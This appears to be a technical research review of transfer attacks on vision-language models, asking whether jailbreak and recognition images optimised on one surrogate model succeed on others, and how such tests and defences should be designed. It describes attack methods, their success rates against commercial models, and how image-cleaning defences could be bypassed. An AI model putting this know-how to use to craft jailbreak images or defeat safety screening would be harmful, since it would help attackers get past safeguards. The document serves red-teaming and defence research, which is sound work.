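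The most useful definition combines the second meaning with a condition from the third. An attack uses one surrogate if its gradients come from one independently trained model, including any random variations the attacker makes of it, and the attacker doesn't use the target's responses to make or choose the image. Researchers should report feedback from the target as a separate item alongside the number of surrogates.

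| Attack | Models obtained | Source of variation | Use of the target's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraBreak | 1 VLM | Shifts, rotations and rescaling | None |
| O-Attack, smallest version | 1 encoder | Crops and dropout | None |
| SEA | 1 VLM | Noise on the encoder's weights | None |
| FORCE, one image | 1 VLM | Nearby images | None |
| FORCE, up to 100 images | 1 VLM | Nearby images | To find an image that works |
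| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | 1 VLM and a small CLIP model | Path between two images | To train the classifiers |

By this definition, the first four rows are single-surrogate attacks. FORCE's results with 100 images are borderline, because the attacker does not use the responses to improve the images but does need them to know which one worked. *Jailbreak Connectivity* does not meet the definition. SEA does, but its attacker must already know which open model the target came from, and outsiders do not know this for most commercial models.

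## Why transfer appears in some experiments and not in others

The experiments differ in many ways besides the number of surrogates. The table compares the main ones, with limits in steps on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Experiment | Attack | Surrogates | Closeness to targets | Limit on the image | Judge | Control | Result on targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | Chosen wrong label | 1 or 4 | Same training data, some of one family | Average change about 30 | Label match | Only correctly labelled photographs | 0–5% with one, 11–46% with four |
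| OPS, 2026 benchmark | Any wrong label | 1 | Different design | 16 steps | Label differs | None for ordinary errors | 91–97% |
| Nie and colleagues | Recognition | 1 to 4 | Unknown (commercial) | 16 steps | Similarity of descriptions | Earlier attacks | 60% with one, 81% with three |
| Qi and colleagues | Toxic text | 1 | Some shared parts | Three limits, and none | Toxicity classifier | Harmless image | −1 to +21 points on average |
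| Niu and colleagues | Jailbreak | 2 or 3 | Some shared parts | None | Three types of answer | None | 23–49% with two, 24–55% with three |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | 1 or 8 | Mostly one suite, different parts | None | Average harm rating | Unoptimised image | No clear gain |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | 1, 2 or 8 | Near copies | None | Average harm rating | Unoptimised image | Near the maximum with eight, except on one target |
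| Lin and colleagues | Jailbreak | 1 | Similar to some targets | 32 steps | Refusal check and harm classifier | No unoptimised image | 2–92% on open VLMs, up to 100 images each |
| Cui and colleagues | Jailbreak | 1 | Same family or unrelated | Smoothness and random transformations | Yes-or-no harm classifier | Text only | 31–32 points above text alone |

### What changes along with the number of surrogates

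UltraBreak transferred from one surrogate, while the jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed with one and with eight. The number of surrogates cannot explain why the two attacks gave opposite results with one surrogate. Two sets of results with eight surrogates also differed, because of how close the surrogates were to the target.

UltraBreak also constrained the image and used a different loss, newer models, different requests and a different judge. It put its requests in fixed wording, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues sent plain ones. That wording may matter even where it has no effect by itself, because it reduces the effect the image needs to have, as the added text did in the Simulated Ensemble Attack. UltraBreak's component ablation kept the wording in every version, so it does not show how well the image would have worked with plain requests.

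Missing baselines can make studies seem to disagree. Lin and colleagues report considerable transfer from ordinary jailbreak images, while Schaeffer and colleagues found almost none. On AdvBench, Lin and colleagues' ordinary attack succeeded on 35% of requests to LLaVA-v1.6, with up to 100 images tried per request. Cui and colleagues tested the same version of LLaVA on the same dataset, also using a HarmBench classifier, and it complied with 21% of requests without any attack. Repeated attempts alone might account for the other 14 percentage points.

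Small choices in the setup can also matter as much as an extra surrogate. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Idefics3, a second surrogate raised the ordinary attack's success by 7 points. Starting from a plain grey image instead of a photograph raised it by 11 points and raised FORCE's success by 19. For classifiers, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the choice of surrogate alone can produce high success rates in a common single-surrogate test, so such tests can overstate how well a new method transfers.

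### Image features and language models

A recognition attack, such as one that makes a model report a ship, only has to mislead the target's encoder. The target's connector is already trained to pass ship-like vectors to the language model as a ship. Many encoders are trained on similar pictures and captions, so if several of them encode a pattern as a ship, another encoder will probably do the same.

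Ordinary training does not teach a VLM that some kind of picture means "comply with this request". A jailbreak optimisation therefore has to find vectors that happen to make one language model comply after one connector has transformed them. Another connector may transform the same vectors differently, even if it is attached to the same encoder and language model.

This fits the findings that recognition attacks succeed at high rates on commercial models, that jailbreaks fail to transfer between VLMs that share an encoder, and that the two-stage model resists images made with its eight closely related models. But shared features are not enough. The targeted attacks of 2016 rarely transferred between classifiers, although later methods with one surrogate did much better.

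The explanation also suggests that jailbreaks should transfer when their images contain something that many VLMs interpret alike. FigStep's written requests are one example, and UltraBreak's text-like patterns might work similarly. A simple first test would be to have each target model describe the UltraBreak image, then check whether the models that give similar descriptions are also the ones it jailbreaks.

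### Inputs and internal representations

Gupta and colleagues propose a more general explanation. They distinguish data-space attacks, which alter the input that every model receives, from representation-space attacks, which alter the vectors inside a particular network. Models trained on similar data learn similar outputs for the same inputs, but their internal representations of those inputs may differ. On this view, data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks do not without some further condition, such as alignment between the models' internal vectors.

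Their theorem covers a very simple case. One network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is an internal vector of H numbers and w is a fixed vector that turns it into an output. A second network uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw instead, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any altered input harms them equally.

If the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal vector, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · (Qδ) in the second. The two changes are equal only under a strict condition on how the two representations are aligned.

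To estimate how often that happens, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation or reflection, independent of the attack. The attacker chooses the δ of a given length that most damages the first network. The share of the damage that carries over to the second network then averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. For H = 4,096, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1.6%. The probability that the effect on the second network is at least a tenth as large as on the first, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

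The theorem's reasoning for one surrogate also applies to several. Suppose the attacker averages the most damaging directions for eight randomly rotated networks. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so an attack of the same length along their average still does about 1/√8, or 35%, of the full damage to each network. The expected damage to a ninth network is still zero. This resembles the forty-model study, in which one image jailbroke eight VLMs but none of the others. Adding surrogates doesn't improve transfer here because the networks' gradients lack the shared part that made averaging help in the earlier illustration of overfitting.

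Gupta and colleagues also tested the distinction on image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed, then used some of them as surrogates to optimise a single change that would make a network give 20 images from one class a chosen wrong label. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other networks as on the surrogates. Changes to the internal vectors transferred much less, although those made at the earliest layer sometimes worked. Using one, three, five or seven surrogates made no clear difference in either case.

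That is a rare direct test of how the number of surrogates affects transfer, but its conditions were unusual. All the networks had the same design and training data, so one surrogate closely resembled the target. The limits on changes to the images were also loose. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the usual 16 steps.

### Does UltraBreak fit this explanation?

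Image jailbreaks are hard to classify as data-space or representation-space attacks. Every VLM receives the same pixels, so by the theorem's definitions they are data-space attacks. Gupta and colleagues instead treat them as representation-space attacks, because the language model's natural input is text and an image reaches it as a disturbance of its internal vectors. The theorem does not cover this analogy. If two VLMs differed only by a rotation after the connector, the second language model would be adapted to that rotation, so the same image would work on both.

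UltraBreak contradicts the broad claim that image jailbreaks do not transfer between VLMs with unrelated internals, because its image raised compliance on GLM-4.1V, a model unrelated to the surrogate. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, UltraBreak optimised its image through the surrogate's encoder, connector and language model, so the space in which the attacker works cannot explain why only UltraBreak's attack transferred.

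Gupta and colleagues say that properties other than alignment may also allow transfer, which makes their hypothesis difficult to refute unless they specify those properties in advance. They note that the image attacks known to transfer tend to make meaningful changes to the picture, aim for toxic text in general, or aim for one specific output instead of a universal jailbreak. They do not know which of these differences matters. UltraBreak is universal and makes models comply with requests, so the last two do not explain its success.

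The results better fit a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which VLMs compute similar functions on the kinds of pictures they were trained on, but not on arbitrary noise. An unconstrained jailbreak image can exploit a region where only the surrogates respond as the attacker intends. UltraBreak's constraints may push the image towards patterns that other VLMs interpret the same way. If so, the image's resemblance to familiar pictures matters more than whether the attack is formally in data space.

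### Measuring similarity

Researchers often compare networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA). They give both networks the same n images, take each network's vectors at some layer, and subtract the average vector. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the first network's vectors for images i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the second network. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

This measure is the cosine between two tables of pairwise similarities, one for each network. It is high if both networks place a dog near a wolf and far from a ship, even if their vectors have different lengths or numbers of entries.

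Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned images to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the vision encoders in LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They found that some earlier layers match better than the final ones, and O-Attack is based on this finding. The result supports the idea that recognition attacks exploit features common to many encoders, but the comparison stops before the connector and covers only open models.

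Using several late visual layers raised the attack's average success on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2% in tests with text guidance but no dropout. However, Nie and colleagues chose those layers by their similarity to the same surrogate's final layer, not to any target model. The gain therefore does not show that similarity between surrogate and target caused the transfer.

CKA also does not change when one network's vectors are rotated, so the two rotated networks in the theorem have a CKA of exactly 1, even though attacks on their internal vectors almost never transfer. Cosine similarity between the two networks' vectors for the same input does detect a rotation. In Gupta and colleagues' text models, some independently developed pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99, even though their cosines were near zero and attacks did not transfer between independent models. The formula for CKA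 printed in their paper also does not subtract the average vector. If their code doesn't either, a large component common to all inputs could push the scores towards 1.

Their result for VLMs also depends on the choice of similarity measure. They write that no two VLMs represented images similarly just after the connector, but this holds only for cosine similarity. The caption to their plots describes CKA at that point as high for some groups.

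The attacks on the vectors leaving the connector could transfer even when the cosine was low. This may be because, by the theorem, the damage from an added vector depends on how the later layers respond to it, not on where ordinary inputs lie. Two related language models may respond similarly to the same added vectors even when their connectors map the same image to different vectors.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

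The best evidence comes from text jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues found that similarity between models and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. They measured similarity at 80% of each model's depth because similarity there predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

One experiment directly increased the similarity between two models' internal vectors by training a Qwen model on Gemma's answers. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks transferred better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also made the models' outputs more alike, which could be the real cause of the better transfer.

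Predicting which attacks will transfer is a different task. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a pretrained language model's internal vectors to predict which text jailbreaks would work on its fine-tuned versions. Accuracy reached about 75% on a version of Llama 2 that the classifiers had not seen. The usefulness of this result depends on what share of jailbreaks transfer, because always guessing the more common outcome could also score well.

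Attacks on image classifiers can transfer for reasons other than similarity between the surrogate and the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that surrogates trained to resist adversarial images produced attacks that worked better across model families, and suggests that these attacks rely on more general features. Ordinary surrogates sometimes did well too, which the paper attributes to their learned features being very similar to the target's. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied a single surrogate's bias toward simple features and found that attacks transferred best when this bias was strongest.

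Image jailbreaks may transfer by the same two routes. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded using near copies of the target as surrogates, and UltraBreak may have succeeded by using features that many VLMs share. If so, a similarity score would predict transfer between near copies better than transfer through shared features. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes testing a model with both surrogates that have high CKA similarity to it and surrogates that have low similarity, which is sensible given this uncertainty.

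### One success and eight-model failures

Eight-model ensembles failed to produce transferable attacks, while UltraBreak succeeded with one constrained surrogate. A simple shortage of surrogates cannot explain both results. Close family resemblance between the surrogate and target models cannot either, since UltraBreak also worked on GLM-4.1V.

Reliance on unfamiliar patterns can explain both results. Eight surrogates may all respond to some meaningless pattern that a ninth model ignores, whereas UltraBreak's constraints make such patterns harder to use. The loss-surface explanation also fits both results, because adding models does not necessarily lead to a flatter minimum. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines the two ideas in a theory where transfer depends partly on how much the surrogates' weaknesses differ from the target's.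 It notes that transforming the input of one model may produce largely redundant variants, but UltraBreak's results suggest that such transformations can still help more than adding several models.

The strongest evidence for the constraints is an experiment in which removing them sharply reduced UltraBreak's transfer while the surrogate, wording and judge stayed the same. This shows that the constraints matter, at least for the images tested, but not why. The text-like patterns and smoother loss plots are only correlational evidence about the mechanism.

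The fixed wording or the newer models could still explain UltraBreak's success. Researchers could separate most of these factors by repeating the attack on the Prismatic models with one surrogate and with eight, each with and without the constraints and the fixed wording. If the constraints produced transfer from one Prismatic model without the fixed wording, we would not need the wording or the newer models to explain UltraBreak's success. If the constraints worked only with eight surrogates, the original ensembles would have failed because they lacked constraints, and using several surrogates would still matter for this group of models.

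## What single-surrogate attacks mean for black-box testing

If UltraBreak transferred because of its constraints and loss, an attack that fails with eight surrogates may work with one after a change of method. So when black-box testers send a model images made on other models, a successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed one is poor evidence that the model has none.

### What success and failure establish

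A successful transfer test shows a weakness in the target model, however many surrogates were used, as long as controls rule out the text and the mere presence of an image as causes. A failed test shows only that this attack, with these surrogates and requests, did not work on this version of the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues go somewhat further. They write in their abstract that VLMs "may be more robust" to transfer attacks than language models or image classifiers, and in their introduction that VLMs "are" more robust. Their statement that they were "largely unsuccessful despite serious efforts" is closer to what the experiments support. The comparison is fair for the standard attack they used, but applying it to VLMs in general assumes that better attacks would not be much more successful, and UltraBreak has since done better on several open VLMs.

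"Robust" is also misleading because it suggests a property of the target model. Every VLM they attacked directly was vulnerable, and the attacks failed only when transferred from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues likewise look for the cause in a mismatch between the models' internal representations. Such a mismatch would not protect a model against an image that relies on something both models share.

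A failed attack is some evidence that a model is robust, and the evidence is stronger if the attack usually works on vulnerable models. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, and the attack never works on robust models. A failure lowers that estimate to 44% if the attack works on 20% of vulnerable models, and to 17% if it works on 80% of them.

Testers can roughly estimate this rate by trying the same image on other models with a known weakness. UltraBreak's image worked on several open VLMs, so its failure on GPT-5 is more informative than that of VAJM, which did not work even on its own surrogate. The eight-model ensembles of Schaeffer and colleagues transferred only to near copies of their surrogates, so there is no evidence they would have detected a weakness in an unrelated VLM.

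### If one surrogate can be enough

An attacker who needs only one surrogate saves memory and time. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, not counting working memory. Eight such models take up about 112 gigabytes, which is too much for a single H100, the data-centre chip that Cui and colleagues used. The attacker could load the models in turn, but this is slower. The published time per step implies that a full UltraBreak run takes about 2.7 hours on that chip. With eight surrogates of the same size, it would take about 22 hours.

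A day of computing would not stop a determined attacker, and the time saved by using a single surrogate matters even less for recognition attacks. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack takes about four minutes per image with three encoders on one consumer graphics card. Finding suitable models may be a bigger obstacle than running them, particularly for someone who knows little about the target.

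A black-box test should include both ensemble and single-surrogate attacks, because a plain ensemble attack can miss a weakness that a better-designed attack finds with one surrogate. An ensemble makes single-surrogate attacks redundant, at best, only when both use the same method.

Developers also get less protection from withholding close relatives of a model, such as its earlier checkpoints. This blocks the attack that worked best for Schaeffer and colleagues, which used eight near copies, but not an attack like UltraBreak, whose image had some effect on the unrelated GLM-4.1V. Withholding relatives probably still helps, because UltraBreak's image had its largest effect on a model from the surrogate's own family.

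### The missing gain on frontier models

The main evidence against a broad threat from single-surrogate jailbreaks is that UltraBreak had no clear effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before asking why, we should check how large an effect had to be for the test to detect it.

Cui and colleagues do not state how many requests they sent to these models, only that they used a subset of SafeBench and AdvBench. The success rates for these models and for smaller commercial models are consistent with a test of 50 requests. The rates of 22.45% and 38.78% equal 11 and 19 successes out of 49, and 37.78% equals 17 out of 45, possibly because a few of the 50 requests produced no usable answer.

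For a success rate p measured on n requests, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is 12 points when p = 25% and n = 50. It is 5 points when p = 60% and n = 315, the number of SafeBench requests in the main test.

The margin of error is even wider for a difference between two rates. On GPT-5, success went from 24% without an attack to 26% with UltraBreak. The margin for this difference is about 17 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 19-point rise. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, success fell from 30% to 20%, with about the same margin, so the image may not have made the model more cautious.

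This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both conditions used the same requests, comparing them request by request could be more precise, but the result would still be inconclusive. A fall from 30% to 20% is a net loss of five successes. The evidence for a real drop would be strongest if five requests changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time.

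A test of this size would also usually miss a moderate effect. Suppose the image really raised success from 25% to 35%. With 50 requests per condition, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need about 325 requests per condition.

None of the increases for the three smaller commercial models is clear by itself under the same calculation, but the increase is clear when the data are pooled. Successes rise from 30 in 150 to 48 in 149, or by 12 points with a margin of about 10. This assumes 50 requests per model before missing answers are excluded, and it ignores that all three tests used the same image. A 12-point rise could have gone unnoticed on GPT-5.

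If the image had little effect, the reason matters to developers. The surrogate may have been too small, as Cui and colleagues believe, in which case the protection will weaken as larger open models appear. If frontier models are instead more robust, a larger surrogate should add little.

Later results count against the strong version of either explanation. Zhang and colleagues had considerable success on GPT-5.6 with an 8-billion-parameter VLM, although their attack also learned from the target's responses. According to eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models*, Cisco researchers raised an attack's success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 28% by optimising heavily blurred images. They found that the optimisation made blurred text legible to the model again and also reduced refusals, so some of the gain may come from restored legibility rather than fewer refusals.

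### A sound test of the number of surrogates

No experiment has compared different numbers of surrogates for a jailbreak with UltraBreak's constraints and loss. A sound comparison would run the same method with 1, 2, 4 and 8 surrogates, using the same amount of computation each time.

Computing eight gradients at every step in each version would be a better way to equalise the computation than adding steps, since longer optimisation can make an image overfit. With one surrogate, the gradients would come from eight randomly transformed copies of the image. Two surrogates would get four copies each, four would get two each, and eight would get one each.

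The choice of surrogates needs as much care as the number. The researchers could start with 16 open VLMs and make one image on each. They could then combine the models at random into eight pairs, the pairs into four groups of four, and those into two groups of eight, making one image on each group. Each model would appear once at every ensemble size, so a few unusually good surrogates could not favour one size over another. If a gradient took as long as an UltraBreak step, the 30 images would need about 650 hours on one H100, which is within reach of many research groups. Repeating the process with new random groups would show how much the results depend on the grouping.

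The researchers should also compare each ensemble with its best single member. If an ensemble beats its average member but not its best one, its main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to pick a good surrogate.

None of the target models should be among the 16 surrogates, and the results should group targets by their similarity to the surrogates: same family, a shared encoder or language model, or no known relation. Otherwise, the effect of similarity could be mistaken for the effect of using more surrogates. For example, if one surrogate in the pool is closely related to a target, only one of the 16 single-surrogate attacks uses it, but one of the two groups of eight includes it.

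Each target needs at least two controls, one with the text alone and one with the same text and the unoptimised starting image. Comparing results for the optimised and unoptimised images measures what the optimisation added. Also testing the plain request would show whether the attack's wording helps or hurts. The judge should count only answers that are both harmful and useful to the person asking. Niu and colleagues also counted answers that mostly rephrased the request.

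The images should also be ones an outsider could send. In their 2026 benchmark of attacks on classifiers, Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images as unrounded numbers inside a program. They recommend first saving each image in a standard format such as PNG or JPG, because rounding or compression may weaken the attack.

Sending more requests cannot make up for testing too few images. Suppose the true success rates of a method's images average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one image and 315 requests, the margin of error is 5 points for that image's success rate but about 20 points for the method's average. Dividing the same 315 requests among eight images reduces the margin for the method's average to about 9 points.

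### What developers report

A developer doesn't need to rely on transfer tests, because it has the weights and can optimise images directly against its own model. If a serious white-box attack fails, that is much better evidence of robustness than failed transfer. A public institute could run the same test if the developer gave it access to gradients. Most academic researchers can only test commercial models from the outside.

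Developers mostly highlight results on other threats. OpenAI says it used intensive automated red-teaming (simulated attacks) to look for universal jailbreaks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Anthropic's summaries for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cover malicious use of agents and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. The Decoder reports that in a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5.

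None of these headline results covers images optimised on a named surrogate. A high refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks measures resistance to the attacks in that set, and images may get past defences that stop text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies here.

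Independent testing has gaps too. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes existing safety evaluations as fragmented. Papers on recognition attacks at least usually name their surrogates. Nie and colleagues list the encoders behind every attack they compare, so readers can see when a stronger result might come from a larger ensemble.

A claim that a model resists optimised images should also specify the attacker's goal. O-Attack succeeded on at least 49% of images for each of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested, including recent models from companies whose earlier models had shown no clear response to UltraBreak. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% of unsafe images before O-Attack altered them and 1.0% afterward. Developers who use a VLM to screen images therefore cannot rely on failed jailbreaks as evidence that the screening resists attack.

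### Defences against transferred images

Letting the model reason for longer before it answers is one possible defence, but Nie and colleagues found no consistent benefit. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. They suggest that reasoning can make the errors worse. However, the percentages are whole numbers, so the test probably used 100 images, which would give this difference a margin of error of about 13 points. The 6-point rise is therefore too small to show that reasoning does harm.

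The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives more figures for image classifiers, covering adversarial training and four other defences. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three try to clean the image before classifying it. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove adversarial changes, while DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The table shows the success of untargeted attacks.

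| Defence | Plain iteration, 1 surrogate | Momentum, 1 surrogate | Momentum, 4 surrogates | DRA, 1 surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 63.0% | 93.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 31.4% | 85.7% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 93.8% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 20.6% | 75.3% |

DRA fine-tunes its one surrogate so that the gradients better match the distribution of real images. It beat the four-surrogate attack by 27 to 55 points on every defence except NRP. DRA succeeded against DiffPure three times in four, but a researcher who had tried only the first three attacks might have concluded that DiffPure stops most transferred images.

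The attackers made all these images on undefended surrogates and did not adapt them to the defences, so an attacker who knew the defence could probably do better. DRA beat plain iteration by at least 31 points on every defence. Both methods benefit from ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs, so those mistakes cannot explain DRA's success.

Most of the defences did much better when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. Learn to Transform, the strongest single-surrogate method in that part of the benchmark, succeeded on 86.8% of images against HGD but on no more than 2.9% against any of the other four. These attacks were not adapted to the defences either, so the low rates don't show how well the defences would work against attacks designed to defeat them.

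To defend VLMs, *CoDefend* (2025) cleans images with a diffusion model and optimises a text prompt. It argues that adversarial training often protects only against known attacks and takes a lot of computation. Cleaning the image avoids retraining the whole VLM, but an attacker can include the cleaning step in the optimisation to search for changes that survive it.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has tested CoDefend in this way. Such an attack would have to compute gradients through the diffusion model's many steps, and would probably have to change the image and text together, because CoDefend acts on both. Without that test, a low attack success rate against CoDefend could be as misleading as the 8.7% for plain iteration against DiffPure.
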